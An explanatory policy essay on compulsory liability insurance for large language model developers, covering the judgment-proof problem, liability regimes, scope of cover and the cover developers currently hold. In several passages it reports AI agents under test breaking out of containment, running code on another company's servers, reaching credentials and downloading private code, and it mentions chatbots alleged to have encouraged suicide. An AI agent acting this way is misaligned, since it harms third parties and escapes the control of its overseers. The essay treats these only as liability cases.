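# Mandatory liability insurance for developers of large language models: minimum cover, reinsurance pools and the pricing of systemic risk

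## Why developers may not pay for the harm they cause, and what insurance can change

Mandatory liability insurance is a legal duty to hold a policy that pays other people for harm the policyholder does to them. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry it, and contractors and the operators of nuclear plants have to show that they can pay for the damage their work may cause. Several legal scholars now propose the same duty for developers of large language models, the companies that train these models on large amounts of text and then release them or sell access to them. The models write prose and computer code, answer medical and legal questions, and increasingly act as "agents", which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

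Some of the harm developers cause falls on users. In November 2025, seven families sued developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide (Reti and Weil, 2026, *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*). Other harm falls on people who never used the system. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that the failures behind that breach, weakened safeguards and broken containment, would also cause the gravest accidents. Requiring developers to carry insurance can affect whether victims are compensated and how much developers spend on preventing harm.

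### How a claim travels

Public liability insurance, or third-party cover, pays people outside the insurance contract for harm the policyholder is legally liable for. It does not cover the policyholder's own losses, such as a burnt-out data center. The policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year. The contract sets a limit, the most the insurer will pay, and normally a retention, the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays.

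Suppose a hospital builds a developer's model into its prescribing software. The hospital is a deployer, a business that uses someone else's model in its own product or work. A fault in the model injures patients, they sue the developer, and a court awards them $300m. The developer holds a policy with a $10m retention and a $200m limit above it. It notifies its insurer when the claim arrives, and the insurer investigates, normally appoints the lawyers and has a large say in whether to settle. After the judgment, the developer pays the first $10m and the insurer pays the next $200m. The developer owes the remaining $90m, and if it cannot pay all of that, the patients receive less than the court awarded.

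The insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If it has kept $50m of the risk on this policy (its retention), its reinsurers reimburse the other $150m. The patients never deal with the reinsurers, but how much risk the reinsurers will accept helps determine how high a limit the insurer could offer. The total that insurers and reinsurers will put at risk on one kind of loss is called the market's capacity.

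A policy's limit per claim can apply to many lawsuits together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a technology company with a $5m limit per claim that loses the data of 100,000 customers. If those customers bring 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes no more than $5m in total, because the suits arise from a single event. Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, also cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to victims of civil wrongs. The size of the defendant's policy therefore matters about as much to most victims as the law does.

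Insurers face moral hazard, the tendency of customers to take less care once someone else bears the loss, and adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want insurance most when the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. An insurer that charges every developer the average price will lose the careful ones, who find it too expensive, and keep the reckless ones, whose claims push the price up again. Insurers usually protect themselves by gathering information about their clients. Trout (2026) describes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* how cyber insurers assess a new client's security before accepting it and have begun to scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. A legal duty to buy cover keeps careful firms in the market but does not help the insurer recognize them.

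### A developer cannot lose more than it owns

An external cost is a loss that an activity imposes on people who had no part in deciding to do it. Liability law makes whoever caused the loss pay for it, so a company weighs possible injuries to strangers along with its other costs. A company that could not pay the full damages a court might award is called judgment-proof, and it has less reason to prevent the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of an electric utility with assets of $100m that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may go ahead because $100m is the most it can lose.

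The same thing can happen to a developer. Suppose a developer has $10bn in assets and its system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100bn of harm. The expected harm, the chance multiplied by the size of the loss, is $1bn a year. A precaution, such as closer monitoring of what the system's agents do, costs $200m a year and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent. This reduces expected harm by $500m a year, so the precaution is worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose at most its $10bn in assets, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $50m a year, which is less than the precaution costs.

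If the law also requires $50bn of cover, with the policy paying first and the developer's own assets next, an insurer that charges exactly what it expects to pay out will charge $500m a year without the precaution and $250m with it. The developer saves $250m in premium and, as before, $50m on its own assets. The total saving of $300m a year covers the cost of the precaution.

| Expected yearly cost, before the $200m for the precaution | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
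|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | $1,000m | $500m | $500m |
| Cost to the developer, uninsured | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| Cost to the developer with $50bn of cover and a risk-based premium | $600m | $300m | $300m |

Victims would also collect $60bn after an accident instead of $10bn. The other $40bn would still go unpaid, which is why the developer's saving falls $200m short of society's.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) gives the general form of the argument. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of harm at that level of care, *h* the size of the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. The socially best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. An uninsured injurer with *y* smaller than *h* minimizes *x + p(x)y*, and so takes too little care. If the law requires insurance and assets totaling *z*,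 and the insurer can see how much care the injurer takes, the injurer minimizes *x + p(x)z* instead. In the example, *z* is about $60bn, and the developer's interest moves closer to the public's as *z* approaches $100bn.

A developer in this position that looked only at expected costs would not buy the policy by choice. The policy would raise its expected yearly cost from $100m to $600m, and a $100bn accident would still bankrupt it. A policy for the whole $100bn would save the company, but nine-tenths of the $1bn premium would pay for losses that the developer could otherwise leave its victims to bear. Shavell reached the same conclusion in 1986, and it is the main economic reason for making the cover compulsory.

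The premium also affects whether the developer releases the system. If the system earns $300m a year, an uninsured developer facing $100m of expected loss will release it, even though running it costs society at least $700m a year in precautions and remaining harm. With the compulsory cover, the developer's own cost is at least $500m, so it would have to find a cheaper way to make the system safer or not release it.

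### What the example takes for granted

Everything above assumes that the developer is liable, which depends on the liability rule and on whether victims can use it. Providers of AI legal services often limit their liability by contract, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026). People who turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer are also badly placed to sue over its advice. Where victims cannot win, insurers pay no damages, so premiums do not reflect the harm.

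The example also assumes that the insurer can observe the precaution and adjusts the premium for it. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer monitors its agents, and charges $500m either way, the precaution saves no premium. The developer still has its own assets at stake, but paying the premium has reduced them to $9.5bn. Halving a 1 percent chance of losing $9.5bn is worth $47.5m, which is less than the precaution was worth with no insurance. Shavell calls this the premium-related form of moral hazard.

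The effect is slight here only because the accident would ruin the developer with or without cover. Moral hazard does more damage when the developer could survive the loss. If the harm were $8bn at the same odds, the precaution would be worth $40m a year to an uninsured developer, but nothing to one with a flat premium and a policy that pays from the first dollar. A $1bn retention would restore only $5m of that incentive.

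Instead of insurance, a legislature could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This does not make any firm less careful, but it shuts out firms that lack the money, including careful ones. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care, but that either may be better if they cannot. He adds that a firm, unlike a private motorist, can often borrow against its future profits to pay a premium. Full cover is therefore desirable for firms that endanger strangers, again provided that insurers can observe care.

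Real premiums tend to fall between the two extremes. An insurer that knows little about a developer's precautions can charge by company size, scale of deployment and economic sector. Trout points out that such a premium rises with the amount of risky activity, even if it doesn't reflect how carefully the developer conducts that activity. The developer would get no discount for monitoring its agents, but it would pay more for a wide release than for a narrow one.

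The insurer must also be able to pay. A catastrophe that exceeded its capital would leave the insurer judgment-proof too, and Weil accepts that premiums would then be a poor measure of the risk. He limits the case for compulsory cover to what he calls the insurable layer, meaning harms that private capital can pay for.

### Whether the large developers are judgment-proof

Trout originally thought the main defect in the industry's incentives was that developers were judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they might owe. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he described an extreme case, in which hardly anyone could pay for a catastrophe after it happened. He moved away from this view in his 2025 article, where he took about $20bn as the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company and asked which developers a judgment of that size would bankrupt. On mid-2025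 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, while smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because they might have been able to raise the money from investors, or the judgment might have scared those investors off. The leading start-ups have grown quickly since, which probably strengthens his conclusion for a $20bn judgment.

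Developers may still be unable to pay for larger losses. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives two reference points: Hurricane Katrina, at an estimated $125bn, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn. Few AI companies could pay the first sum, and none could be relied on to pay one like the second. Friedman observes that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages, is itself a kind of moral hazard, because the public bears the unpaid losses as an insurer would.

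If Trout's ceiling reduced cover in the worked example from $50bn to $20bn, the precaution would save the developer 0.5 percent of $30bn, or $150m, so the developer would not spend $200m on it. The precaution breaks even at $30bn of cover. For harms on this scale, the incentive argument therefore works only with more cover than Trout thinks commercial insurers can supply to one firm, which is why proposals so often include pools, bonds and government guarantees.

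Trout also objects that the model is too simple, because it counts only a company's current assets and leaves out future profits. He says his intuition is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20bn in cash. He thinks the race for market share, the benefit rivals get from a company's safety research, and the overconfidence of young companies matter more. These pressures also support the case for insurance, but for different reasons. An insurer that covers several developers gains from research that protects them all, and a premium gives managers a yearly bill for the risk of a remote disaster. The evidence on whether insurers reduce risk in practice is mixed. On judgment-proof behavior itself, Trout cites studies of environmental liability that find strong signs of it.

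### Insurance beside fines, licenses and audits

A fine, like a damages award, cannot take more than a company owns. Licensing and safety rules apply before the harm and do not depend on the company's wealth, but the regulator must know what to require. Shavell also noted that a firm that obeys every rule still does not pay for the harm that remains. Audits supply the expertise regulators lack. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private verifiers. Weil objects that a verifier chosen and paid by the developer has reason to be lenient, while an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. He would still keep public oversight for the extreme risks that premiums do not reflect.

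Insurance is a limited remedy. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), it settles who pays but not who is responsible or why. It is also an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites a 2002 industry study in which victims received only 42 percent of what defendants paid out, and he concludes that the better justification for compulsory cover is its effect on incentives. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability, which makes a developer pay without proof of fault, could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth. A duty to insure also lets insurers block an activity by refusing to cover it. Nearly all major oil terminals refuse tankers without liability cover, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from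 the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Iranian oil exports plummeted when the tankers carrying them could not get it.

A legislature that wants to require developers to carry liability insurance has several decisions to make, roughly in this order. It must choose which harms and companies to cover, then find out what insurers will sell, because a requirement that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Only then can it set a minimum amount of cover, which someone has to price with little loss history and the danger that one faulty model could injure thousands of people at once. It also needs a way to share losses too large for one insurer among developers and investors, and must decide whether the government should act as reinsurer for losses beyond that. Finally, it must consider the safety conditions that insurers attach to their policies and how to stop the companies that must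 buy the cover from shaping the scheme to suit themselves.

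## Choosing which harms and which developers the duty covers

A liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so a duty to insure can help only where developers are liable for the harm. In 2025 the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* on advanced AI suggested that encouraging insurance might by itself lead companies to take account of the harm they do to others. Weil and Arnold (2025) replied in comments on the draft that a company that does not expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it, and that forcing it to buy a policy does not help. A company may avoid paying because the law has gaps, legislators have granted immunities, a federal statute overrides state law, or victims never sue.

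The developer in the earlier example paid $500m a year for $50bn of cover. If its victims would win their claims after only one accident in ten, the insurer would charge $50m a year. The $200m precaution would then save the developer $30m a year instead of $300m. Of that $30m, $25m would be saved in premium and $5m on the developer's own assets.

Some commentators want to protect developers from lawsuits if they publish safety information or accept outside audits. Weil and Arnold regard such "safe harbors" as historically unusual and warn that they would remove developers' incentive to take any precaution the law does not list. A legislature that passed both a broad safe harbor and a duty to insure would require firms to insure against a liability it had abolished.

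### Who owes what under each rule

Negligence and product liability already apply to some AI harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, argues for adding strict liability and making wider use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a separate regime for catastrophes.

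| Rule | Who is liable | Up to what amount | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US state law) | Anyone who failed to take reasonable care | No general cap | A reasonable precaution that the defendant omitted, and that the omission caused the harm |
| EU product liability | The maker of the product, the maker of a defective component, and the importer if the maker is outside the EU | No cap | A defect, damage, and a causal link, with some help from presumptions |
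| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | No general cap | That the danger typical of the activity caused the harm |
| Trout's regime for catastrophes | The developer alone | A cap in the statute, well above the developer's assets | That a "Critical AI Occurrence" caused the harm |
| Weil's punitive damages | A developer or deployer that already owes compensation | The expected harm from a related risk too large to insure | An ordinary claim, plus the connection to the larger risk |

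### US negligence and Section 230

In most US injury claims against developers, victims have to show negligence, which Weil thinks they will find extremely difficult. They have to name a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and current law does not count "don't build it" or "don't release it" as one. But developers cannot excuse themselves simply by showing that their rivals are equally lax. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat owner for not carrying a working radio, although most owners did without one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. The paper concludes that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can already influence what a court considers reasonable.

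A chatbot's developer may also have a defense that a car maker lacks. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which is why a web forum is not liable for its members' posts. It is an open question whether the law protects a chatbot's developer. The developer can argue that the model recombines other people's writing in response to a user's request. A claimant can answer that the model composes the words, and that the law does not protect a company that helped create the content. A claimant may also be able to avoid the issue by suing over the product's design, for example its failure to end a conversation about suicide.

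If courts held that Section 230 protects developers, much of the liability for what chatbots tell people would disappear, and compulsory cover for it would pay out little. Section 230 is less likely to protect a developer whose agent breaks into a computer, because the claim does not concern publishing. A US statute requiring insurance could settle the question by stating that Section 230 is no defense to the insured claims, though only Congress could do that.

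### The European rules

The EU planned two liability laws covering AI and has kept one. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault in national courts. The Commission formally withdrew it, and the notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

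The surviving law is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected that date in May 2026 because the original wording, "after 9 December", left products first sold on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. A model already on sale stays under the 1985 law until someone modifies it substantially, which a software update can do. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June 2026 Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* listed ten countries with draft laws and only Hungary as having adopted one. Britain's Law Commission opened a consultation on treating software and AI as products on 8 October 2026 and expects to report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A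 "Product"* (2026).

The European Union's directive treats software as a product even if customers reach it only over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The directive's recitals, its introductory explanatory passages, add that the victim does not have to explain the AI system's inner workings.

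The company can still avoid liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That defense could matter a great deal for models, whose abilities sometimes surprise their developers. But under one recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm caused by that behavior. Courts will have to reconcile the recital with the defense.

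Neither contracts nor national laws may limit what a company owes under the directive. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. A business that loses income because a model fails would have to claim under its contract or national law. The directive also excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book. A model is clearly software, but a developer may argue that a harmful sentence its model wrote is only information. The directive makes companies liable without requiring them to insure, so a European insurance duty would need a separate law.

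### Strict liability, with and without a cap

US courts already impose strict liability on people who blast with dynamite or keep wild animals, because these activities remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. Weil would have courts treat the training and release of unpredictable, hard-to-control AI systems the same way, or have state legislatures tell them to. Victims would no longer have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. But the doctrine applies only to uncommon activities that carry a high risk of physical harm, so it suits the training of a powerful new model better than the daily use of an office chatbot. Courts would probably have to decide case by case which systems qualify.

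Trout wants the legislature to draw that line in advance, using the US nuclear industry as a model. His "Critical AI Occurrence" is an event that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The definition might refer to the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the involvement of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. After such an event, the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, but it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the accident or had failed to limit the damage.

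Trout would make this liability exclusive, so that victims could sue only the developer. He cites economic research which finds that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, and that deployers become less able to prevent it as models become more autonomous. He would also cap the liability. He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap much above $200bn would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. He accepts that caps reduce incentives in principle, but points out that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, so a higher cap backed by compulsory insurance is an improvement.

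That is true only if the liability cap is high enough. The precaution in the earlier example broke even when the developer had $30bn of cover on top of its own $10bn. If the legislature capped liability at $30bn in all, the developer would not take the precaution, however much cover it had to buy. Kierans and colleagues make the related point that capping what a nuclear operator pays does not limit the harm an accident can do.

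The words "easily could have" cause a different problem. They let someone with a modest injury from a near-disaster use the strict rule, but only after a judge, or a government official who certifies such events, decides how close the disaster came.

### Punitive damages for risks nobody can insure

Some disasters would cause more harm than even an insured developer could pay for. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Weil would make the company pay earlier, when a smaller accident exposes the same weakness. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he says developers and deployers should expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

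Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1tn of harm, which is an expected harm of $1bn a year. Suppose it also has a 10 percent chance each year of a related accident causing $100m of harm. To make the developer bear the expected cost of the larger harm, a court would add $10bn of punitive damages to the $100m of compensation for the accident, because a 10 percent chance of paying $10bn has an expected cost of $1bn a year.

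Weil argues that the court should add this sum only to the extent that the cheapest further precaution against the small accident would also reduce the risk of the large one. Without this condition, a developer could prevent small accidents, which serve as warnings, and leave a catastrophe as likely as before.

Current US law does not allow this. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that has not happened. Trout raises four objections: the idea may violate constitutional due process, related smaller accidents may be hard to find, courts would estimate the probabilities inconsistently, and a developer might respond by hiring better lawyers. The constitutional objection is serious because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the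 award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. Inconsistent estimates matter as much, because the award would rise to $100bn if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Weil concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability works badly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. This is partly why he also wants developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous abilities of their models. Before training or releasing a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to accept the risk, and the insurer may be more cautious than the developer. But the insurance could not easily pay the punitive damages. Some states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurers to cover them, and a $10bn award would take everything the developer in the earlier example owns. A mandate written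 now should therefore assume that insurance will pay only compensatory damages.

### Routine harm or catastrophe, and whose

The argument for compulsory cover is strongest for catastrophes, because the largest developers can pay ordinary claims themselves. Weil and Arnold add that people who deal with a developer, such as deployers and users, can in principle bargain over who bears a loss, whereas strangers cannot. They also think that unnecessary lawsuits are least likely where the trigger for liability is clear and rare. But a small developer may be unable to pay for even one serious injury.

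If the duty covers only large losses, the statute has to require that losses from the same cause be added together. Otherwise, the duty might not cover a faulty model that causes 10,000 people to lose $30,000 each, because every claim is small even though the total is $300m. The statute also has to specify whether "the same cause" means one conversation, one defect or one model.

The law also has to specify which developers it covers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This legal meaning of the term is narrower than the economic one. The Commission can designate other models, for instance because many businesses use them. Trout would adjust the operation count for improvements in algorithms, since a better method produces a more capable model from the same computing. Weil would assess the model's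 abilities instead. Operations are easier to count before training, but abilities are a better guide to the danger. Either test could exempt a small company whose companionship app harms teenagers, which is acceptable only if the scheme is meant for catastrophes.

Holding deployers liable as well as developers can get victims more money, but it uses more of insurers' capacity. In the hospital example, a court awarded the patients $300m, and the developer and its insurer covered $210m, not counting the developer's remaining assets. Under the EU rule, the patients could claim the full amount from the developer or from the hospital as maker of the prescribing software. If the hospital could pay $60m, they would be at most $30m short. Under Trout's exclusive rule they would have no claim on the hospital, although he intends that rule for catastrophes.

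If victims could claim only from the developer, insurers would not have to cover the same fault many times over. If victims can also sue a thousand deployers, all of them need insurance against one mistake, and an insurer that covers several of them could face a much larger total loss. The developer's insurer could be allowed to recover money from careless deployers, but those deployers would then need cover again.

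The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can run and alter a copy. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside commercial activity, and places the liability on a company that builds it into a commercial product. A developer loses the exemption by charging money for the software or, in most cases, by taking personal data in exchange.

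A blanket exemption from the insurance duty would be a poor choice, because the developer cannot correct or withdraw copies that others have downloaded. But making the developer pay for every change anyone makes to a copy seems excessive. A reasonable compromise is to hold it responsible for changes it should have expected, including the removal of safeguards, and the modifier responsible for new dangers. The EU rule is similar in part. Unless product-safety rules set another test, a person who makes a change that the original maker foresaw in its risk assessment does not become a new manufacturer. The original maker may still avoid liability if it proves that the defect arose later and outside its control.

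Deliberate misuse raises the question of whether a developer should pay for somebody else's crime. Nuclear operators do if their security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI companies. Under the EU directive, a company whose product was defective cannot reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the damage. The practical argument for including misuse is that criminals can rarely pay, but developers might refuse many legitimate requests to protect themselves. Limiting liability to cases in which the model gave substantial help that the attacker could not easily have obtained elsewhere would partly meet that objection, though the parties could dispute whether the help met that test.

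### A draft definition and four events

A draft combining these choices might read: *The developer of a model whose training took more than 10^25 operations must insure its legal liability for death, bodily or diagnosed psychiatric injury, damage to property and destruction of data, suffered by anyone else as a result of training, testing, using or misusing the model, to the extent that losses from one cause exceed $100m.* The $100m figure is illustrative, and the developer would pay losses up to that amount itself.

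The first case is a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, like those that families filed in November 2025. In the United States, the family would have to identify a missing safeguard and prove that it would have prevented the death, and might also have to defeat a Section 230 defense. In the EU, for a model released under the new directive, they would have to prove that the model was defective but not that the developer was careless. If they won $20m, the developer would pay all of it, because the policy covers only losses above $100m. If seven families each won $20m, the insurer would owe $40m of the $140m total, but only if the seven deaths had one cause. The developer would argue that they had one cause, and the insurer would dispute it. The statute should therefore define a single cause, perhaps as the same dangerous behavior in the same version of a model.

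Authors may be able to make a developer pay under copyright law for copying their books to train a model, though the developer may argue that the copying was lawful. The rules for injuries do not apply to these claims, and the compulsory policy would not cover them because the authors' loss is financial. Excluding them seems right, since a developer knows what it copies and can buy a license beforehand, and an insurer that paid for deliberate copying would encourage more of it. The exclusion also keeps a large judgment for authors from using up the money meant for injured people.

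The draft does worse on the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, reached credentials and internal data, and downloaded private code. On September 29, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew the agents lacked proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

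Negligence looks like the most promising basis for a claim, because earlier warning signs would help show which precaution OpenAI omitted. The EU directive would not help Hugging Face, because it is a company and the data it lost control of was professional. Strict liability for dangerous activities concerns physical harm, and there was none. Trout's regime would apply only if a court found that the agents could easily have caused a catastrophe.

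Even if OpenAI lost the suit, a liability policy would pay legal costs at most, because a court order to control its agents is not an award of damages. Hugging Face could seek the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing its systems, but the draft covers the destruction of data, and downloading code does not destroy it. The definition should add the cost of dealing with unauthorized access. Insurers also commonly refuse to pay for harm that the policyholder intended, so the statute should specify that an agent's deliberate act does not count as the developer's own. The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, but public liability insurance does not cover OpenAI's own losses.

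Finally, an attacker might get a model to write software that shuts down a regional power grid for a week, killing patients who depend on electrical equipment, spoiling food and costing businesses $5bn of income. In a US negligence case, the families would have to show that the developer should have foreseen such an attack and could reasonably have prevented it. In the EU they would have to show that the model was defective, and following a criminal's instructions does not obviously make a model defective. Under Trout's regime, damage to critical infrastructure could bring the event within the definition, and the families would need to prove only that the model's help caused the deaths.

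If any of these claims succeeded, the policy would pay for the deaths and the spoiled food above the first $100m. It would pay nothing for the $5bn of lost income, because the draft does not cover income lost without injury or property damage, and tort law usually does not compensate it either. A legislature that wants businesses to recover such losses has to create the liability first and then extend the insurance to match. Any legislature must also decide whether insurers may exclude terrorism and acts of war, since an attack on a power grid could be either.

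## Finding out what cover developers can buy today

The draft duty would make a developer insure its liability for deaths, injuries and damage above the first $100m. Whether a developer could comply depends on what insurers will sell, so whoever designs the duty has to compare the damages the company might owe with the cover that would pay them. Both amounts are easy to overstate. Estimates of damages often include copyright claims, which the draft leaves out, and a company's total insurance limit may include cover that would not pay injured third parties.

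Suppose a developer reports $500m of liability cover. An insurer the developer owns provides $200m, and another $100m covers only intellectual property claims. The cost of defending earlier lawsuits has used up $50m of the rest, because many professional and cyber policies count legal costs toward the limit. That leaves injured third parties with $150m of cover from outside the company, or less if the insurer can argue that the policy does not cover harm by AI. The designer of a mandate also has to add up policies across the industry, since the same insurers and reinsurers may back several developers. If four developers each hold $150m from one group of insurers, that group has put $600m at risk and may refuse to cover a fifth.

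Developers and insurers rarely publish their policies, so most publicly available figures on cover come from unnamed sources or from companies that sell AI insurance. Before setting minimum cover, a legislature could order developers to file their policies in confidence, including any endorsements (amendments that insurers attach to a standard policy).

### The cover OpenAI and Anthropic have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the insurance broker Aon. Semafor noted that the report contained conflicting figures, so $300m is best read as an upper estimate. CSIS still relied on the figure in 2026, but liability policies normally run for a year, so OpenAI has probably renewed or replaced this cover since. The figure probably excludes the company's ordinary cyber and general liability policies, which might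 also pay for some harm caused by AI.

Estimates of exposure are even less certain. Insurers specializing in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100bn of direct damage, as reported in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The table compares OpenAI's reported cover with that estimate and three other amounts.

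| Amount | Size | OpenAI's $300m as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors | $1.5bn | 20% |
| The most Trout thought commercial insurers could cover for one company | $20bn | 1.5% |
| Cover at which the $200m precaution in the earlier example breaks even | $30bn | 1% |
| AIUC's estimate of direct damage from an AI catastrophe | $100bn | 0.3% |

CSIS puts the developers' litigation exposure at roughly ten times their cover. In a catastrophe, their exposure would be more than 300 times their cover. Cover of this size also does little for safety. In the earlier example, a $300m policy would raise the developer's potential loss from $10bn to $10.3bn, so the precaution would save it $51.5m a year instead of $50m.

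Insurers are unwilling to put much money at risk on AI developers, mainly because one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. They have enough money to cover other large risks. CSIS points out that a single large company can buy several billion dollars of property insurance.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5bn settlement with authors whose books it had copied from pirate sites. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), and *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* (The Decoder) reports that the company used internal resources to help pay. The case is weak evidence about injury claims, but it shows that a single group of claimants can win more than insurers will pay.

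Anthropic warned about limits on cover in the registration statement for its stock market listing, made public on October 26, 2026. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, it said that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. It added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

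The warning about uninsured losses in Anthropic's IPO filing should carry some weight, because the company was trying to attract investors and had little reason to exaggerate those losses. Companies selling shares do list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and risks take up nearly a third of the 335-page filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning puts no figure on the shortfall, so a legislature cannot use it to set minimum cover.

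### Paying from the developer's own money

A company that cannot buy enough insurance can self-insure by setting aside its own money for claims. In 2025 OpenAI was considering using some of the roughly $60bn it had raised from investors for this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calculates from the registration statement that Anthropic has raised $141bn and still holds $131bn. On paper, that is enough to pay for the whole $100bn accident in the earlier example.

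This weakens the claim that the richest developers are judgment-proof, at least for losses of that size. But Anthropic has not reserved the money for victims, and by thezvi's account it has committed to buying roughly $800bn of computing power, so much of the cash could be gone by the time a court reached a judgment. If the company went bankrupt, victims would compete with its suppliers and lenders for whatever remained. An insurance policy would still be available to pay them, provided the insurer was solvent.

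Some companies insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own and that insures only them. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea. Suppose a developer with $10bn of assets puts $2bn into a captive, which issues it a policy with a $2bn limit. After a $100bn accident, victims collect $2bn from the captive and $8bn from the rest of the company. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition" because victims would have collected the same $10bn without it.

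A captive can still bring its owner tax advantages, and it can buy reinsurance. If reinsurers agreed to pay $1.5bn of the captive's $2bn policy, victims could collect up to $11.5bn, ignoring the cost of the reinsurance. The extra $1.5bn would come from the reinsurers, who have the same reasons as other insurers to avoid AI developers.

A captive could help victims if the law stopped the developer from taking the money back, since the $2bn would then be available to pay claims, much as under Shavell's minimum asset requirement. But nobody outside the company would have judged the risk or set the price, so a mandate needs a rule on how far a captive's policy counts towards the minimum.

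### What the specialist insurers sell

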